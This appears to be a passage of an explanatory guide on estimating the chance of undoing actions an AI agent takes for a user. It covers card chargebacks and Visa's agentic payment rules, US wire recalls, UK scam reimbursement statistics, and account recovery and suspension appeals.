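4. The issuer reviews the evidence and either gives up the claim or presses it again.
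5. If neither side gives way, the network arbitrates. It can rule against the cardholder, and the losing side normally pays its fees.

The cardholder doesn't control the last two steps. Arbitration fees can exceed the price of a small purchase, so an issuer may drop a good claim or refund the customer with its own money.

Visa's grounds for a chargeback include fraud and, according to its *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, merchandise or services that the buyer never received. *Visa updates and clarifications to dispute rules language*, a notice from the payment processor Forte, lists others, including misrepresentation, a credit that the seller didn't process, and cancelled merchandise or services. A chargeback therefore mostly enforces duties that the seller already has, and a seller's refusal to do a favour isn't a ground for one.

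This limits what a chargeback adds for the two cameras. A buyer who returns the $800 camera on time and in the right condition but gets no money has grounds for one. If the shop made its "all sales final" term clear, a buyer who regrets the $740 camera has grounds only if the manager agrees to a refund and the shop then fails to pay it. Suppose the manager agrees 60% of the time and 5% of the promised refunds never arrive. Without chargebacks, the buyer's chance of getting the money back is 57%. If chargebacks recover 80% of the unpaid refunds, the chance rises to 59.4%, but they don't help the 40% of buyers the manager turns down.

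Cardholders usually have 120 days to file a dispute, with an outer limit of 540 days, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025), a guide from another seller of dispute services. The outer limit matters for purchases such as a holiday booked a year ahead. Some claims also have a waiting period. When a travel agency cancels a service, Visa makes the issuer wait 30 days before filing a claim for non-receipt, unless the filing deadline would pass first.

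A seller who keeps promising to look into a complaint can use up most of the time allowed for disputing a charge without ever refusing. It is usually sensible for an agent to ask the seller first, but it should also set a date for going to the card issuer.

### The issuer's decision

McKenzie writes that an entry-level employee of the issuer makes almost all the important decisions in a card dispute, and that issuers differ greatly on cases that look very similar. Issuers that seek "premium" customers side with those customers more often than mass-market banks do. McKenzie thinks such issuers would probably approve every chargeback automatically if the card network let them.

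Javelin's survey of 100 chargeback executives at US issuers suggests why. Among the issuers, 76% saw customers use the card more after winning a non-fraud dispute, and 27% saw them use it less after losing one. An issuer that approves a claim can please its customer at the seller's expense. For small disputes, some issuers credit a valued customer as a courtesy instead of pursuing the seller, so the buyer gets the money back although the original payment stands.

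The law also favours the customer. In the US, Regulation Z lets people who paid by credit card dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate and credit the account if the claim is valid, and in practice the merchant bears the loss, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

An average across all issuers would hide these differences, much as an average over all of a shop's customers did. If one of a user's cards comes from a bank that approves 90% of claims like theirs and another from a bank that approves 60%, the agent can improve the chance of a refund by paying with the first. No one publishes approval rates by issuer in a convenient form, but an agent's operator could record the outcomes of its users' disputes and compare banks.

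### Why sellers win 45% of disputes and recover 11%

Sellers win 44.6% of the disputes in which they send evidence, but they recover only 10.7% of the dollars in all chargebacks, including those that nobody fought. Redo takes both figures from Chargebacks911's 2026 Chargeback Field Report.

If sellers fight 240 of 1,000 chargebacks of $100 each and win 107 (44.6%), they recover $10,700 of the $100,000, or 10.7%. The real share that sellers fight must be higher than 24%, because issuers press some claims again and win them back. If issuers reverse one in five of the sellers' wins, sellers have to fight 300 chargebacks to end up with the same $10,700.

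A cardholder's chance of keeping the disputed money changes as the dispute proceeds. Just after the issuer files, it is about 89%, since the seller's average chance of recovering the money is about 11%. If the seller then sends evidence, the cardholder's chance falls to about 55%, or a little more if the issuer is willing to press the claim again. If the seller misses the deadline to reply, the cardholder is nearly certain to keep the money. An agent that tells its user "89%" on the day of filing should revise that estimate when the seller responds.

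The value of the purchase also affects whether a seller contests the dispute. At a 44.6% win rate, a seller recovers about $27 on average by contesting a dispute over a $60 jumper, which may not cover the work, but about $357 for an $800 camera. A buyer disputing the camera payment can expect the seller to send any evidence they have.

A seller can defeat a claim of fraud by showing, for example, that the buyer logged in to an existing account from the same IP address as before, and that the parcel reached an address the buyer had used for an earlier, undisputed order. Customers who check out as guests leave less of this evidence.

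Both percentages need some caution. The survey's 250-plus merchants reported their own results, and Chargebacks911 sells help with disputes, so it gains if sellers think they are losing recoverable money. Redo, which sells a competing tool, blames the low recovery rate on an "operations problem", with winnable cases expiring because nobody files them. Clements reports that only about 34% of the merchants had a dedicated chargeback team or department head, which gives this explanation some support. But sellers presumably also drop cases they expect to lose. If so, the 44.6% comes from their better cases, and they would win a smaller share if they fought everything.

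Sellers may soon fight many more disputes. Visa is piloting a tool that uses generative AI to write their replies and predicts which disputes they can win. Even if sellers win few of the extra cases, they would recover more than 10.7% overall, and cardholders would keep less than 89%.

For a purchase with a genuine ground, the chance that a chargeback returns the money is

P = P(issuer files in time) × [1 − P(seller fights) × P(seller wins in the end)]

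Suppose a camera never arrived and the issuer files 90% of such claims. With the survey's 10.7% as the product inside the brackets, the chance of getting the payment back is 0.9 × (1 − 0.107), or about 80%. If the seller has a signed delivery receipt and will certainly use it, the average doesn't apply, and even the 55% for contested cases may be too high.

### Who files

Consumers win almost 90% of disputes, according to the white paper from Mastercard. This is close to the 89% above, but the consumer figure can include claims that an issuer paid as a courtesy, while the sellers' figure covers only disputes in which the issuer has filed a chargeback.

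Neither is the chance of undoing a purchase picked at random, because people who file disputes differ from people who don't. Most who file have something to complain about. Those who simply regret a purchase mostly know that they have no claim and don't try. The following numbers are invented, but they show how large the difference can be. They describe 100 buyers who all want their money back:

| Why the buyer wants the money back | Buyers | Share who file | Filers | Success rate if they file |
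|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item never arrived | 20 | 90% | 18 | 95% |
| The item was faulty or not as described | 30 | 60% | 18 | 90% |
| The buyer changed their mind | 50 | 4% | 2 | 40% |

Of the 38 buyers who file, about 34 (90%) succeed. If all 100 filed, 66 would succeed. A buyer who has changed their mind has at most a 40% chance, because the two such buyers who filed probably had the strongest cases. Some of those who filed may also have lied, so an honest buyer can't count on the same success. According to Visa figures quoted by Redo, about 20% of fraud disputes are misuse by the cardholder, rising to 30% at large online merchants.

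Javelin's estimate of how many chargebacks sellers could prevent has the same problem. Customers go straight to the issuer in 75% of disputes, and sellers resolve 75% of the cases that come to them first. Javelin concludes that chargebacks and related enquiries would fall by 50% to 60% if everyone contacted the seller first, which fits 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. But this assumes that the cases that now go straight to the issuer are as easy for sellers to settle as the ones that come to them first. According to the white paper, victims of fraud tend to go to the issuer, often because they have never dealt with the seller, and a seller can't satisfy them by answering a question.

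The pool of filers is also small compared with the number of purchases. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. In dollars, cardholders charged back $34 billion that year, by Mastercard's count. Redo quotes the Nilson Report's total of $51.92 trillion for card spending worldwide in 2024, of which $34 billion is about 0.07%. Even compared with US spending alone, it would be only about 0.25%. (The white paper also puts disputes at 14% of credit card purchase volume and 28% of debit card volume. Those can't be shares of spending, or disputes would run to trillions of dollars.)

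The agent should first identify why its user might want to undo the purchase, then look for the success rate among people who disputed a payment for that reason. For a camera, the likely reasons might be a fault, a failed delivery and a change of mind, each with its own probability and chance of success.

### When an AI agent made the purchase

The figures so far come mostly from purchases that people made themselves. AI agents have only recently begun to buy things at scale, so there is no long record yet of how disputes over their purchases end. TinyFish's newsletter article *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* recounts that in July 2026 Visa announced live purchases by agents at four European merchants, with more than 30 issuers taking part.

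The existing grounds for disputing a card payment make some outcomes predictable. If an agent buys a camera and it arrives broken or never arrives, the buyer has the same complaint as anyone else. The harder case is when the seller does everything right but the agent chooses badly. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets all of a user's instructions but has a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and check their bags in again. The ticket is useless to the passenger, even though it is valid and the airline described it accurately.

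The user could argue that they never authorized this purchase, since anyone booking a flight wants one they can catch. Under US law, that argument is weak against the bank. For debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, Regulation E presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent their credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the agent had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that oversteps its instructions.

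FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* calls the result for debit payments a gap in consumer protection. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price. The drafters of the rules assumed that a customer either authorized a payment or didn't, but here the customer authorized the agent without authorizing the purchase in any ordinary sense.

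The flight also doesn't fit the grounds about goods and services, because the airline delivered what it promised. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* notes that Visa has no dispute code for "delivered exactly as promised, not what I'd have picked," and that Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide has no code specific to agents either.

Goodwin warns merchants that customers will be tempted to describe such regrets as "not as agreed" under Regulation Z. Some of these claims will probably succeed, given how issuers treat good customers. An agent should still leave them out of its estimate of reversibility, because the user would have to misdescribe what happened. The user could honestly claim misrepresentation if the seller did misdescribe the product, for example by giving a false written answer about the lenses.

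### Visa's April 2026 rules

Visa released its framework for purchases made by agents on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). The framework places most of the duties on the company that provides the agent. According to Goodwin, the provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the rules require identity checks under Visa's specifications and a token in place of the card number.

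The purchase must also meet criteria the cardholder has set, and the order confirmation must include any limits on cancelling. TinyFish reports that this confirmation must be kept for at least 120 days. In return for these protections, the cardholder is responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to the rules quoted by TinyFish.

According to Visa, its system for agents checks that the agent's request for payment credentials matches the user's authenticated instructions, and that the merchant's request for payment matches the agent's request. These checks should stop an agent from spending $900 when the user set a limit of $800. But if the agent buys a $740 camera from an approved shop and the camera doesn't fit the user's lenses, the checks can't catch the mistake unless the instructions mentioned the lenses.

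The estimate changes mainly for claims of fraud. A user who says "I didn't buy this" now faces a record of their own instructions, which is likely to be better evidence than a familiar internet address. Claims that the goods never arrived or were faulty should be about as likely to succeed as before.

The same record can help a user whose agent didn't follow instructions. A user who wrote "Buy this camera from this shop for under $800 by Friday" can easily show that the agent bought the wrong one, but "find me a good camera" proves very little. The user would naturally bring such a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin points out that following Visa's rules doesn't protect a provider from customers who say it broke its contract or exceeded their instructions. A payment from the provider would be compensation, since the seller keeps the sale. The chance of getting one is hard to estimate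 because the division of liability is "largely unresolved" once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud, according to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*.

Users should also keep their own copies of the instructions and the order confirmation. A dispute over a holiday booked long in advance can arise well after 120 days, when others may no longer be required to keep the confirmation.

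According to FBT Gibbons, Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, so for its cards these questions depend on rules it wrote for other kinds of payment. Visa acknowledges in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that when agents pay other agents in a chain, there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong".

An agent can also lose its user the chance of a chargeback by not paying by card. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Payments through x402 settle instantly and have no chargebacks. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but they generally do so only for courts and law enforcement. If a camera seller accepts both cards and stablecoins at the same price, an agent should pay by card if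 reversibility matters.

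## Estimate the chance of recalling a bank transfer

If a bank transfer goes to the wrong account, or to a seller who never delivers, the sender has to ask the banks, and often the recipient, to return the money, because there is no card network to appeal to. The chance of success depends on how far the transfer has got, why the sender wants the money back and who has it now.

### Cancelling a US wire

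In the US, the main rule for cancelling a wire is section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model set of business laws that the states have adopted. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, gives the sender less control as the wire moves along:

1. Before a bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it by telling the bank early enough for it to act. If the bank uses a security procedure, the cancellation has to pass it, unless the bank agrees to cancel anyway.
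2. After a bank accepts the order, the sender needs that bank's agreement, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. If the bank has already sent its own order to the next bank, it has to cancel that one too.
3. After the recipient's bank accepts the order, that bank's agreement is no longer enough. The wire must also have been unauthorized or a mistake of one of three kinds: a duplicate, a payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it, or a payment of more than the recipient was entitled to.

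At the first stage, the sender has a power, in Hohfeld's sense, to undo the transfer. Fedwire settles immediately, so this power may end as soon as the sender's own bank has processed the order.

Regret isn't one of the grounds for cancelling a wire at the third stage. If a buyer wires $740 for the camera and then finds that it doesn't fit their lenses, they can't cancel the wire even if both banks are willing, because the seller was entitled to the price. The seller can still send $740 back as a new payment, but that is an ordinary refund, and the chance that the manager agrees to it is 60%.

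A valid cancellation legally undoes the bank's acceptance, but the recipient may have spent the money by then. The recipient's bank can recover the money from its customer only as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows. Under Section 4A-211, the sender must pay the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if the cancellation fails, unless the parties agree otherwise. An agent that wants to recall a small wire should first find out what the attempt might cost.

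### Why a bank agrees to send money back

At the second and third stages, the bank is free to refuse, so a recall is only a request to undo the transfer. Banks commonly handle these requests with the "hold harmless" agreements described earlier, in which the sending side promises to cover the other bank's risk.

As an invented example, suppose a bank returns $1 million and has a 1% chance of later learning that its customer was entitled to the money. If the sending bank hasn't promised to cover that loss, the expected cost of returning the money is $10,000. If the sending bank has promised and is 99.9% certain to pay, the expected cost falls to $10, which is small compared with the value of staying on good terms with another bank. If the receiving bank has never heard of the sender and thinks there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise, the expected cost is $5,000, and refusing looks sensible.

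McKenzie says recalling wires works partly because they mostly pass between sophisticated parties acting in good faith, through institutions with a reputation for honesty. Wires are also usually large enough to be worth an employee's time, unlike most payments. A household that sends $200 to the wrong account may therefore get less help than a company that sends $2 million.

Both conditions are harder to meet across borders. A bank may not know the other bank, or which country's courts would enforce its promise. McKenzie writes that banks in Japan and the United States can still reverse wires between the two countries because nearly all belong to a group of banks that trust each other, but many banks elsewhere don't.

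McKenzie guesses that banks use hold-harmless agreements to reverse about $4.5 billion every few days. This suggests recalls are routine, but it doesn't show how likely one is to succeed, because nobody has counted the requests banks refused. A company whose agents send many wires could record the receiving bank, the reason, the hours since the transfer and the outcome for each recall request.

### Citibank's $900 million mistake

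In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them about $900 million, enough to pay off the loan, and nearly all of it was Citibank's own money. Citibank noticed within a day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million.

These lenders had an argument that a stranger wouldn't have, because Revlon owed them the money, although it wasn't due until 2023. New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor didn't cause the mistake or know about it. In February 2021, a federal judge ruled for the lenders on this basis. The payments matched Revlon's debt to the cent, and the judge found that the lenders had reasonably believed Revlon was repaying early. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It held that the rule didn't apply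 to a debt that wasn't yet due, and that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payments.

So Citibank got back about 45% of the money by asking, and the rest was still in dispute 25 months later.

We can't estimate a success rate from one famous case, especially since it became famous partly because a phone call usually fixes mistakes like this. The case does show that a recall can fail for years even when the sender's mistake is obvious to everyone. It also suggests that the chance of a recall depends on whether the recipient has any claim to the money, which an agent can check. An agent that pays a struggling customer's invoice three months early should expect more resistance than one that pays a stranger by mistyping an account number.

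### The UK's rules for victims of scams

The UK publishes much better numbers, but they cover a narrower problem, *authorised push payment* (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a transfer. In 2019, many large banks signed a voluntary code promising to reimburse victims, with exceptions such as for customers who had ignored warnings.

Reimbursement rates under the code varied widely between banks. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) collected figures from the 14 largest banking groups, not all of which had signed the code. According to its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), these groups reimbursed 60% of the money their customers lost in scams before 7 October 2024, counting only cases closed in 2024. Nationwide reimbursed 85% and Danske Bank 24%.

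Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, sets out the reimbursement rules that became mandatory on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally reimburse the victim within five business days, or 35 if it needs more information, and the bank that received the money contributes half. The duty covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. The victim has 13 months from the last payment to report the scam. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to avoid.

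The duty doesn't cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, usually, transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also doesn't help someone who mistypes an account number, because nobody deceived them.

Under these rules, banks compensate victims with their own money, and the thief may keep the original payment. For a victim who only wants their balance back, this is about as good as a recall. But the UK figures are poor evidence of how often banks recover a transfer, so an agent shouldn't apply them to a misdirected US wire.

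### Choosing the denominator

Reports on the new rules give three success rates, 65%, 88% and 97%, because each compares the money repaid with a different total.

Frontier Economics calculates that firms repaid 65% of all confirmed scam losses that victims claimed. That total includes losses above the cap and, at several firms, losses from scams that the rules don't cover.

According to the PSR (2026), firms repaid 88% of the value of the claims they accepted, at least in part, in the first 18 months. They accepted only about 69% of claims by number in that period (301,500 of 438,300), so the 88% excludes many claims that they didn't accept.

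The 97% comes from the PSR's announcement of the evaluation, which describes it as the rate for claims "in-scope of the policy" and doesn't explain the calculation. It probably leaves out money that the rules don't require firms to repay. In the first year, firms repaid £173 million, so the claims they accepted came to about £197 million. About £5 million of the shortfall was above the cap. If firms also deducted the full £100 from 60% of the 157,000 or so claims they paid, that accounts for another £9 million. Excluding both amounts raises the rate from 88% to about 95%. (An unrelated 97%, in a PSR (2025) update, is the share of claims that firms resolved within 35 days.)

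All these rates can describe the same money. As a simplified example, suppose scam victims lose £100,000 between them. In the PSR's survey, 49% of victims never tried to get reimbursed, so assume the victims in this example claim only half their losses, £50,000. Their banks repay £32,500 of that.

| Share repaid | Denominator | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| About 33% | The £100,000 that all the victims lost | To judge how well the system protects everyone, including people who never ask |
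| 65% | The £50,000 that victims claimed | Before the payment, or before the bank has assessed the claim |
| 88% | The £36,900 in claims that banks accepted at least in part | After the bank has accepted the claim |
| 97% | Probably the £33,500 that the rules required banks to repay | To check whether banks follow the rules |

The right denominator includes everyone who was in the user's position when the estimate was needed. An agent deciding whether to make a transfer doesn't know whether a bank would later accept a claim, so 88% is too high. But if the agent would certainly file a claim, it can leave out the victims who never filed one, so 33% is too low. The 65% is a reasonable starting point if the payment turns out to be a scam, but it isn't the chance of undoing transfers in general.

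The share of claims reimbursed can also be very different from the share of money reimbursed. For scams over CHAPS, a UK system for large transfers, Frontier Economics found that banks reimbursed 86% of claims but only 38% of the money, presumably because some losses were far above the cap. The 86% figure is more relevant to someone who loses £2,000, and the 38% figure to someone who loses £500,000.

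The type of scam matters for the same reason. In the PSR's figures for 2024, purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives, made up 73% of cases but 27% of the money lost. Investment scams made up 4% of cases and 25% of the money. An average weighted by money therefore gives investment scams much more weight than their share of cases, and purchase scams much less.

### Did the duty help?

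Using nearly the same measure for both periods, Frontier Economics found a rise from 54% before the change to 65% afterwards. The figure rose from 64% to 73% for firms that had followed the voluntary code, and from 16% to 35% for the others. The figures of 60% before the change and 88% afterwards have different denominators, so the 28-percentage-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of the gain.

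Even the 11-point gain depends on which data are used. Figures for personal customers from the banking trade body UK Finance, which Frontier Economics also reports, imply that firms returned about 64% of losses in 2025, up from 60% in 2024 but below the 68% returned in 2023. UK Finance includes some payments that the evaluation leaves out, such as transfers within one bank, and treats recovered money differently. The rise among firms outside the code is large enough to be convincing, but the size of the overall gain is less certain.

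The evaluation also asked whether the duty had reduced fraud, since banks that have to pay for scams have a reason to stop them. Every bank came under the rules at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to use as a control. Frontier Economics instead compared monthly losses before and after, using this regression:

F_t = α + β₁ × Transition_t + β₂ × After_t + seasonal terms + ε_t

F_t is the value of scam payments that victims made in month t, and α is its average from April to December 2023, adjusted for season. Transition_t is 1 from January to September 2024, when banks were preparing for the change, and 0 otherwise. After_t is 1 from October 2024. The seasonal terms allow for higher losses from June to September, and ε_t is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

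The estimate of β₂ was a fall of £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. The estimated monthly fall was £7.0 million with the transition starting three months earlier and £5.5 million with it starting three months later.

β₂ includes the effects of everything that changed between 2023 and 2025, so Frontier Economics tried to connect the fall to the new duty by looking at which firms had improved. Firms that receive scam payments had generally owed victims nothing under the old code, and now they owed half. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. The duty could explain this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next anyway. In interviews, firms also said that the duty had prompted or sped up their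 spending on controls, which is some evidence that it contributed to the fall.

UK Finance (2026) objected that the method misses scams that take a long time to discover. The regression counts only scams reported within six months, but the average victim of a romance scam makes 9.7 payments before realising what has happened. UK Finance counts losses when a bank closes the claim, and on that measure losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. Investment losses rose 40% and purchase losses 20% (Financial Planning Today, *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, 2026), while impersonation losses fell 12% (City AM, *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*).

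Frontier Economics replies that many claims from 2025 concern scams that happened before the duty began. That is a good answer for investment scams, which can take 18 months to come to light, but a less complete one for other scams. Without investment scams, UK Finance's figures for claims involving Faster Payments, the UK's main instant transfer system, were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The evaluation's own data show a 20% rise when sorted by claim date.

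Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the duty doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, according to Frontier Economics. If the duty caused that whole increase, the net reduction would be £34 million a year instead of £73 million. Scams that people discover quickly probably became less costly, but it is too early to estimate the total effect.

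An agent estimating reversibility should treat the level of fraud and the reimbursement rate separately, because the level of fraud affects how often a user will need to undo a transfer, while the reimbursement rate affects how often they will succeed.

### What the banks still decide

The new duty gave customers a right to reimbursement, but banks still judge whether each claim meets the conditions. After the change, individual firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of losses. Frontier Economics warns that some of this variation comes from differences in how firms keep records and which scams their customers fall for. But the firms also apply the rules differently. One rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while most of the larger firms rejected less than 1%, or none, for this reason. Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as *civil disputes*,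 meaning disagreements about goods or services, while others rejected 2% or less.

A buyer's chance of getting a bank transfer reimbursed depends largely on whether the purchase was a scam or a civil dispute. Suppose a buyer transfers £740 to a shop for a camera that never arrives. If the shop never meant to send it, this is a scam, and the buyer's bank should reimburse the £740, though it may deduct £100. If an honest shop went out of business before sending it, this is a civil dispute, and the bank owes nothing. The buyer often can't tell which it was. If they had paid by card, they could have sought a chargeback in either case. If the camera arrives and the buyer doesn't want it, the reimbursement rules don't apply.

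The boundaries may soon become clearer. The PSR planned to consult from December 2026 on changes that could include guidance on customer caution and civil disputes, and to publish its decision in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). Until then, an agent whose user has accounts at several banks has reason to find out how each one treats such claims.

The rules define a scam as deceiving a *consumer* into transferring money, so it is unclear how they apply when an AI agent makes the payment. If a fake shop fools a shopping agent and the user never sees the website, a bank could argue that nobody deceived its customer, and the customer could answer that the agent was acting for them. If the agent clicked past a scam warning, the bank might also argue that the customer ignored the warning. An agent that sees such a warning should stop and show it to the user before sending any money.

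## Estimate the chance of recovering an account

Recovering an account depends mainly on whether the provider will let the user back in, because the provider usually still has everything in the account. This differs from recalling a bank transfer, where the bank has to get the money back from someone.

When someone asks for an account back after losing a phone or password, or after a thief has taken it over, the provider has to decide whether that person is the owner. If the provider suspended the account, it has to decide whether the suspension was right. A passport helps prove ownership but rarely helps reverse a suspension. If the provider suspended the account because of what a thief posted from it, the owner has to prove ownership and also contest the suspension.

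### The steps of recovery

Suppose a user asks an agent to wipe an old phone that holds the app generating their login codes. Many services use *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof, such as one of those codes, as well as the password. After the wipe, the user can try to get back in roughly this order:

1. **Backup codes or another signed-in device.** For a user who has prepared, this is in practice a unilateral undo.
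2. **Recovery contacts.** The provider sends a code to a second email address or phone number. Some services instead let a friend vouch for the user, which makes the friend a deciding party too.
3. **Identity checks.** The provider asks for something the owner should know, such as when they opened the account, or for an ID document or selfie. An agent may be able to look up the date, but it can't pose for the selfie.
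4. **Human support.** An employee considers whatever else the user can offer, and may refuse.

Many people are poorly prepared for the first step. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, examined the settings of Google and Apple users and found that many would be locked out of their accounts if they lost a single device. Backup codes are also easy to lose. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, found that Google users trying to recover an account passed only about 7% of requests for a printed backup code. The agent should therefore ask the user to find the codes before it wipes the phone.

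### A test on 71 websites

In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a user loses both their phone and their backup codes. They opened accounts on 71 websites, turned on multi-factor authentication, and came back a week later with the password and their email but without the phone or codes. If a site had no automated way to recover the account, they told its support team that they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet in it.

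The researchers regained 37 accounts (52%), lost 30 (42%) and never got an answer about the other four. In six of the failures they couldn't reach anyone, in some cases because free accounts came with no support. Ten sites refused to let anyone in without the original login method or the recovery method set up beforehand. Another 13 wanted documents such as an ID card or bank receipts, which the researchers declined to send. If all 13 had accepted an owner's documents, the success rate would have been 70%.

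Access to email was enough for 26 of the 37 recoveries. If all 26 depended on that access, someone who had also lost their email would have recovered at most 11 of the 71 accounts, or 15%. So an agent should be most careful with the email account that a user's other accounts rely on.

Because the account was barely used, some support teams also reasoned that there was no harm in letting the researchers back in, while others saw no harm in the researchers losing it. An account with ten years of history gives its owner more evidence of ownership, but it also gives the provider more reason to be careful, so it isn't clear whether 52% is too high or too low for such an account.

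Help pages are a poor guide to the chance of recovering an account. Amft and colleagues read the pages of 1,303 sites, and about a quarter of the sites didn't publicly explain how to recover from losing the second proof of identity. On the 71 sites they tested, the recovery process never matched the instructions perfectly.

### Letting owners in and keeping impostors out

A provider could let more owners in by asking for less proof, but more impostors would get in too. Doerfler and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off at Google, using data from 2018. The phishers in the table had already tricked the owners into giving up their passwords.

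| Check | Owners who passed during recovery | Phishers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on a phone linked to the account | 55% | 1% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 42% | 4% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 8% |
| Answer a security question | 22% | 7% |
| Give the date the account was opened | 13% | 9% |
| Give the phone number on file | 61% | 74% |

The owners' figures are low partly because they include people who gave up or tried a different check. Google also chose checks based on what each account had set up, so the rows describe somewhat different groups of people.

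Tapping a phone lets in more owners and fewer phishers than a text message does, but it only works for people who still have the phone. It is harder to decide whether to accept weaker proof from everyone else. Suppose 950 owners and 50 phishers ask to recover accounts. At the rates in the table, a text-message check lets in 399 owners and two phishers, while asking for the phone number lets in about 580 owners and 37 phishers. That is roughly five more owners for each extra phisher, so the looser check is worthwhile only if letting in a phisher does less than about five times as much harm as shutting out an owner. This might be true of an account for saving recipes, but probably not of someone's main email account.

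Phishers did better than owners on the phone number check, probably because they had asked victims for the number on their fake login pages. Knowing the number is therefore no evidence that the person is the owner, although the check did stop the automated bots in the sample.

Only 49.7% of recovery attempts at Google succeeded in the same session, but 93.8% of users got in within a week. Google doesn't let someone who fails a check move to a weaker one, so many of the users who got in later had probably found a trusted device or network in the meantime. The sample covered only people recovering from a familiar device or network, so 94% is too optimistic for someone who has permanently lost their only phone. Their situation is closer to that of the researchers with the lost backpack.

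Help desks face the same trade-off. In *Domijn* (2026), researchers phoned companies that register web addresses to find out what a caller needed to get into an account. None of their attempts succeeded, and one company could do nothing without a customer number. This is reassuring for owners who have their number, but those who have lost it may be locked out too.

Instagram's recovery process recently let impostors into other people's accounts. An AI-assisted support tool could send locked-out users a link to reset their password. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a bug elsewhere in the system prevented it from checking whether the email address belonged to the account, so impostors could have links sent to themselves. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that 20,225 people were affected between 17 April and 31 May. Multi-factor authentication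 protected the accounts that used it, but it also makes recovery harder for owners who lose their phones.

Providers rarely publish both error rates. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. A 30% relative rise could be from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%, so an agent can't use it to estimate the chance of recovery without knowing the starting rate.

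### Appealing a suspension

A user whose account is suspended normally appeals to the provider first. In the EU, the Digital Services Act regulates this appeal and adds a second stage for social media and other online platforms.

The first stage is a complaint to the platform itself. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay" if the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't warrant it. A wrongly suspended user is therefore entitled to have the suspension reversed, but the platform judges whether its own decision was wrong. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of global revenue for falling short of their obligations on appeals, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The threat of a fine gives platforms a good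 reason to run a working appeals process, but it doesn't determine how they should decide a particular case.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, with 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints at the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. Both figures combine suspended accounts with deleted posts and other decisions. Someone who has lost an account can use them as a starting point, but the rate for suspensions alone could be quite different.

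If the complaint fails, the user can take it to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, counts suspensions separately in its *Transparency Report* (2026). By March 2026, it had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. The centre needs to see the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, or about 50 accounts, which is about 1% of the eligible requests.

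When a platform sends nothing, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Users won 88% of the centre's decisions if defaults are counted and 59% if they aren't. These figures cover all kinds of dispute, including complaints about posts that platforms had left up. The centre doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, so nobody can say how many users who won by default got their accounts back.

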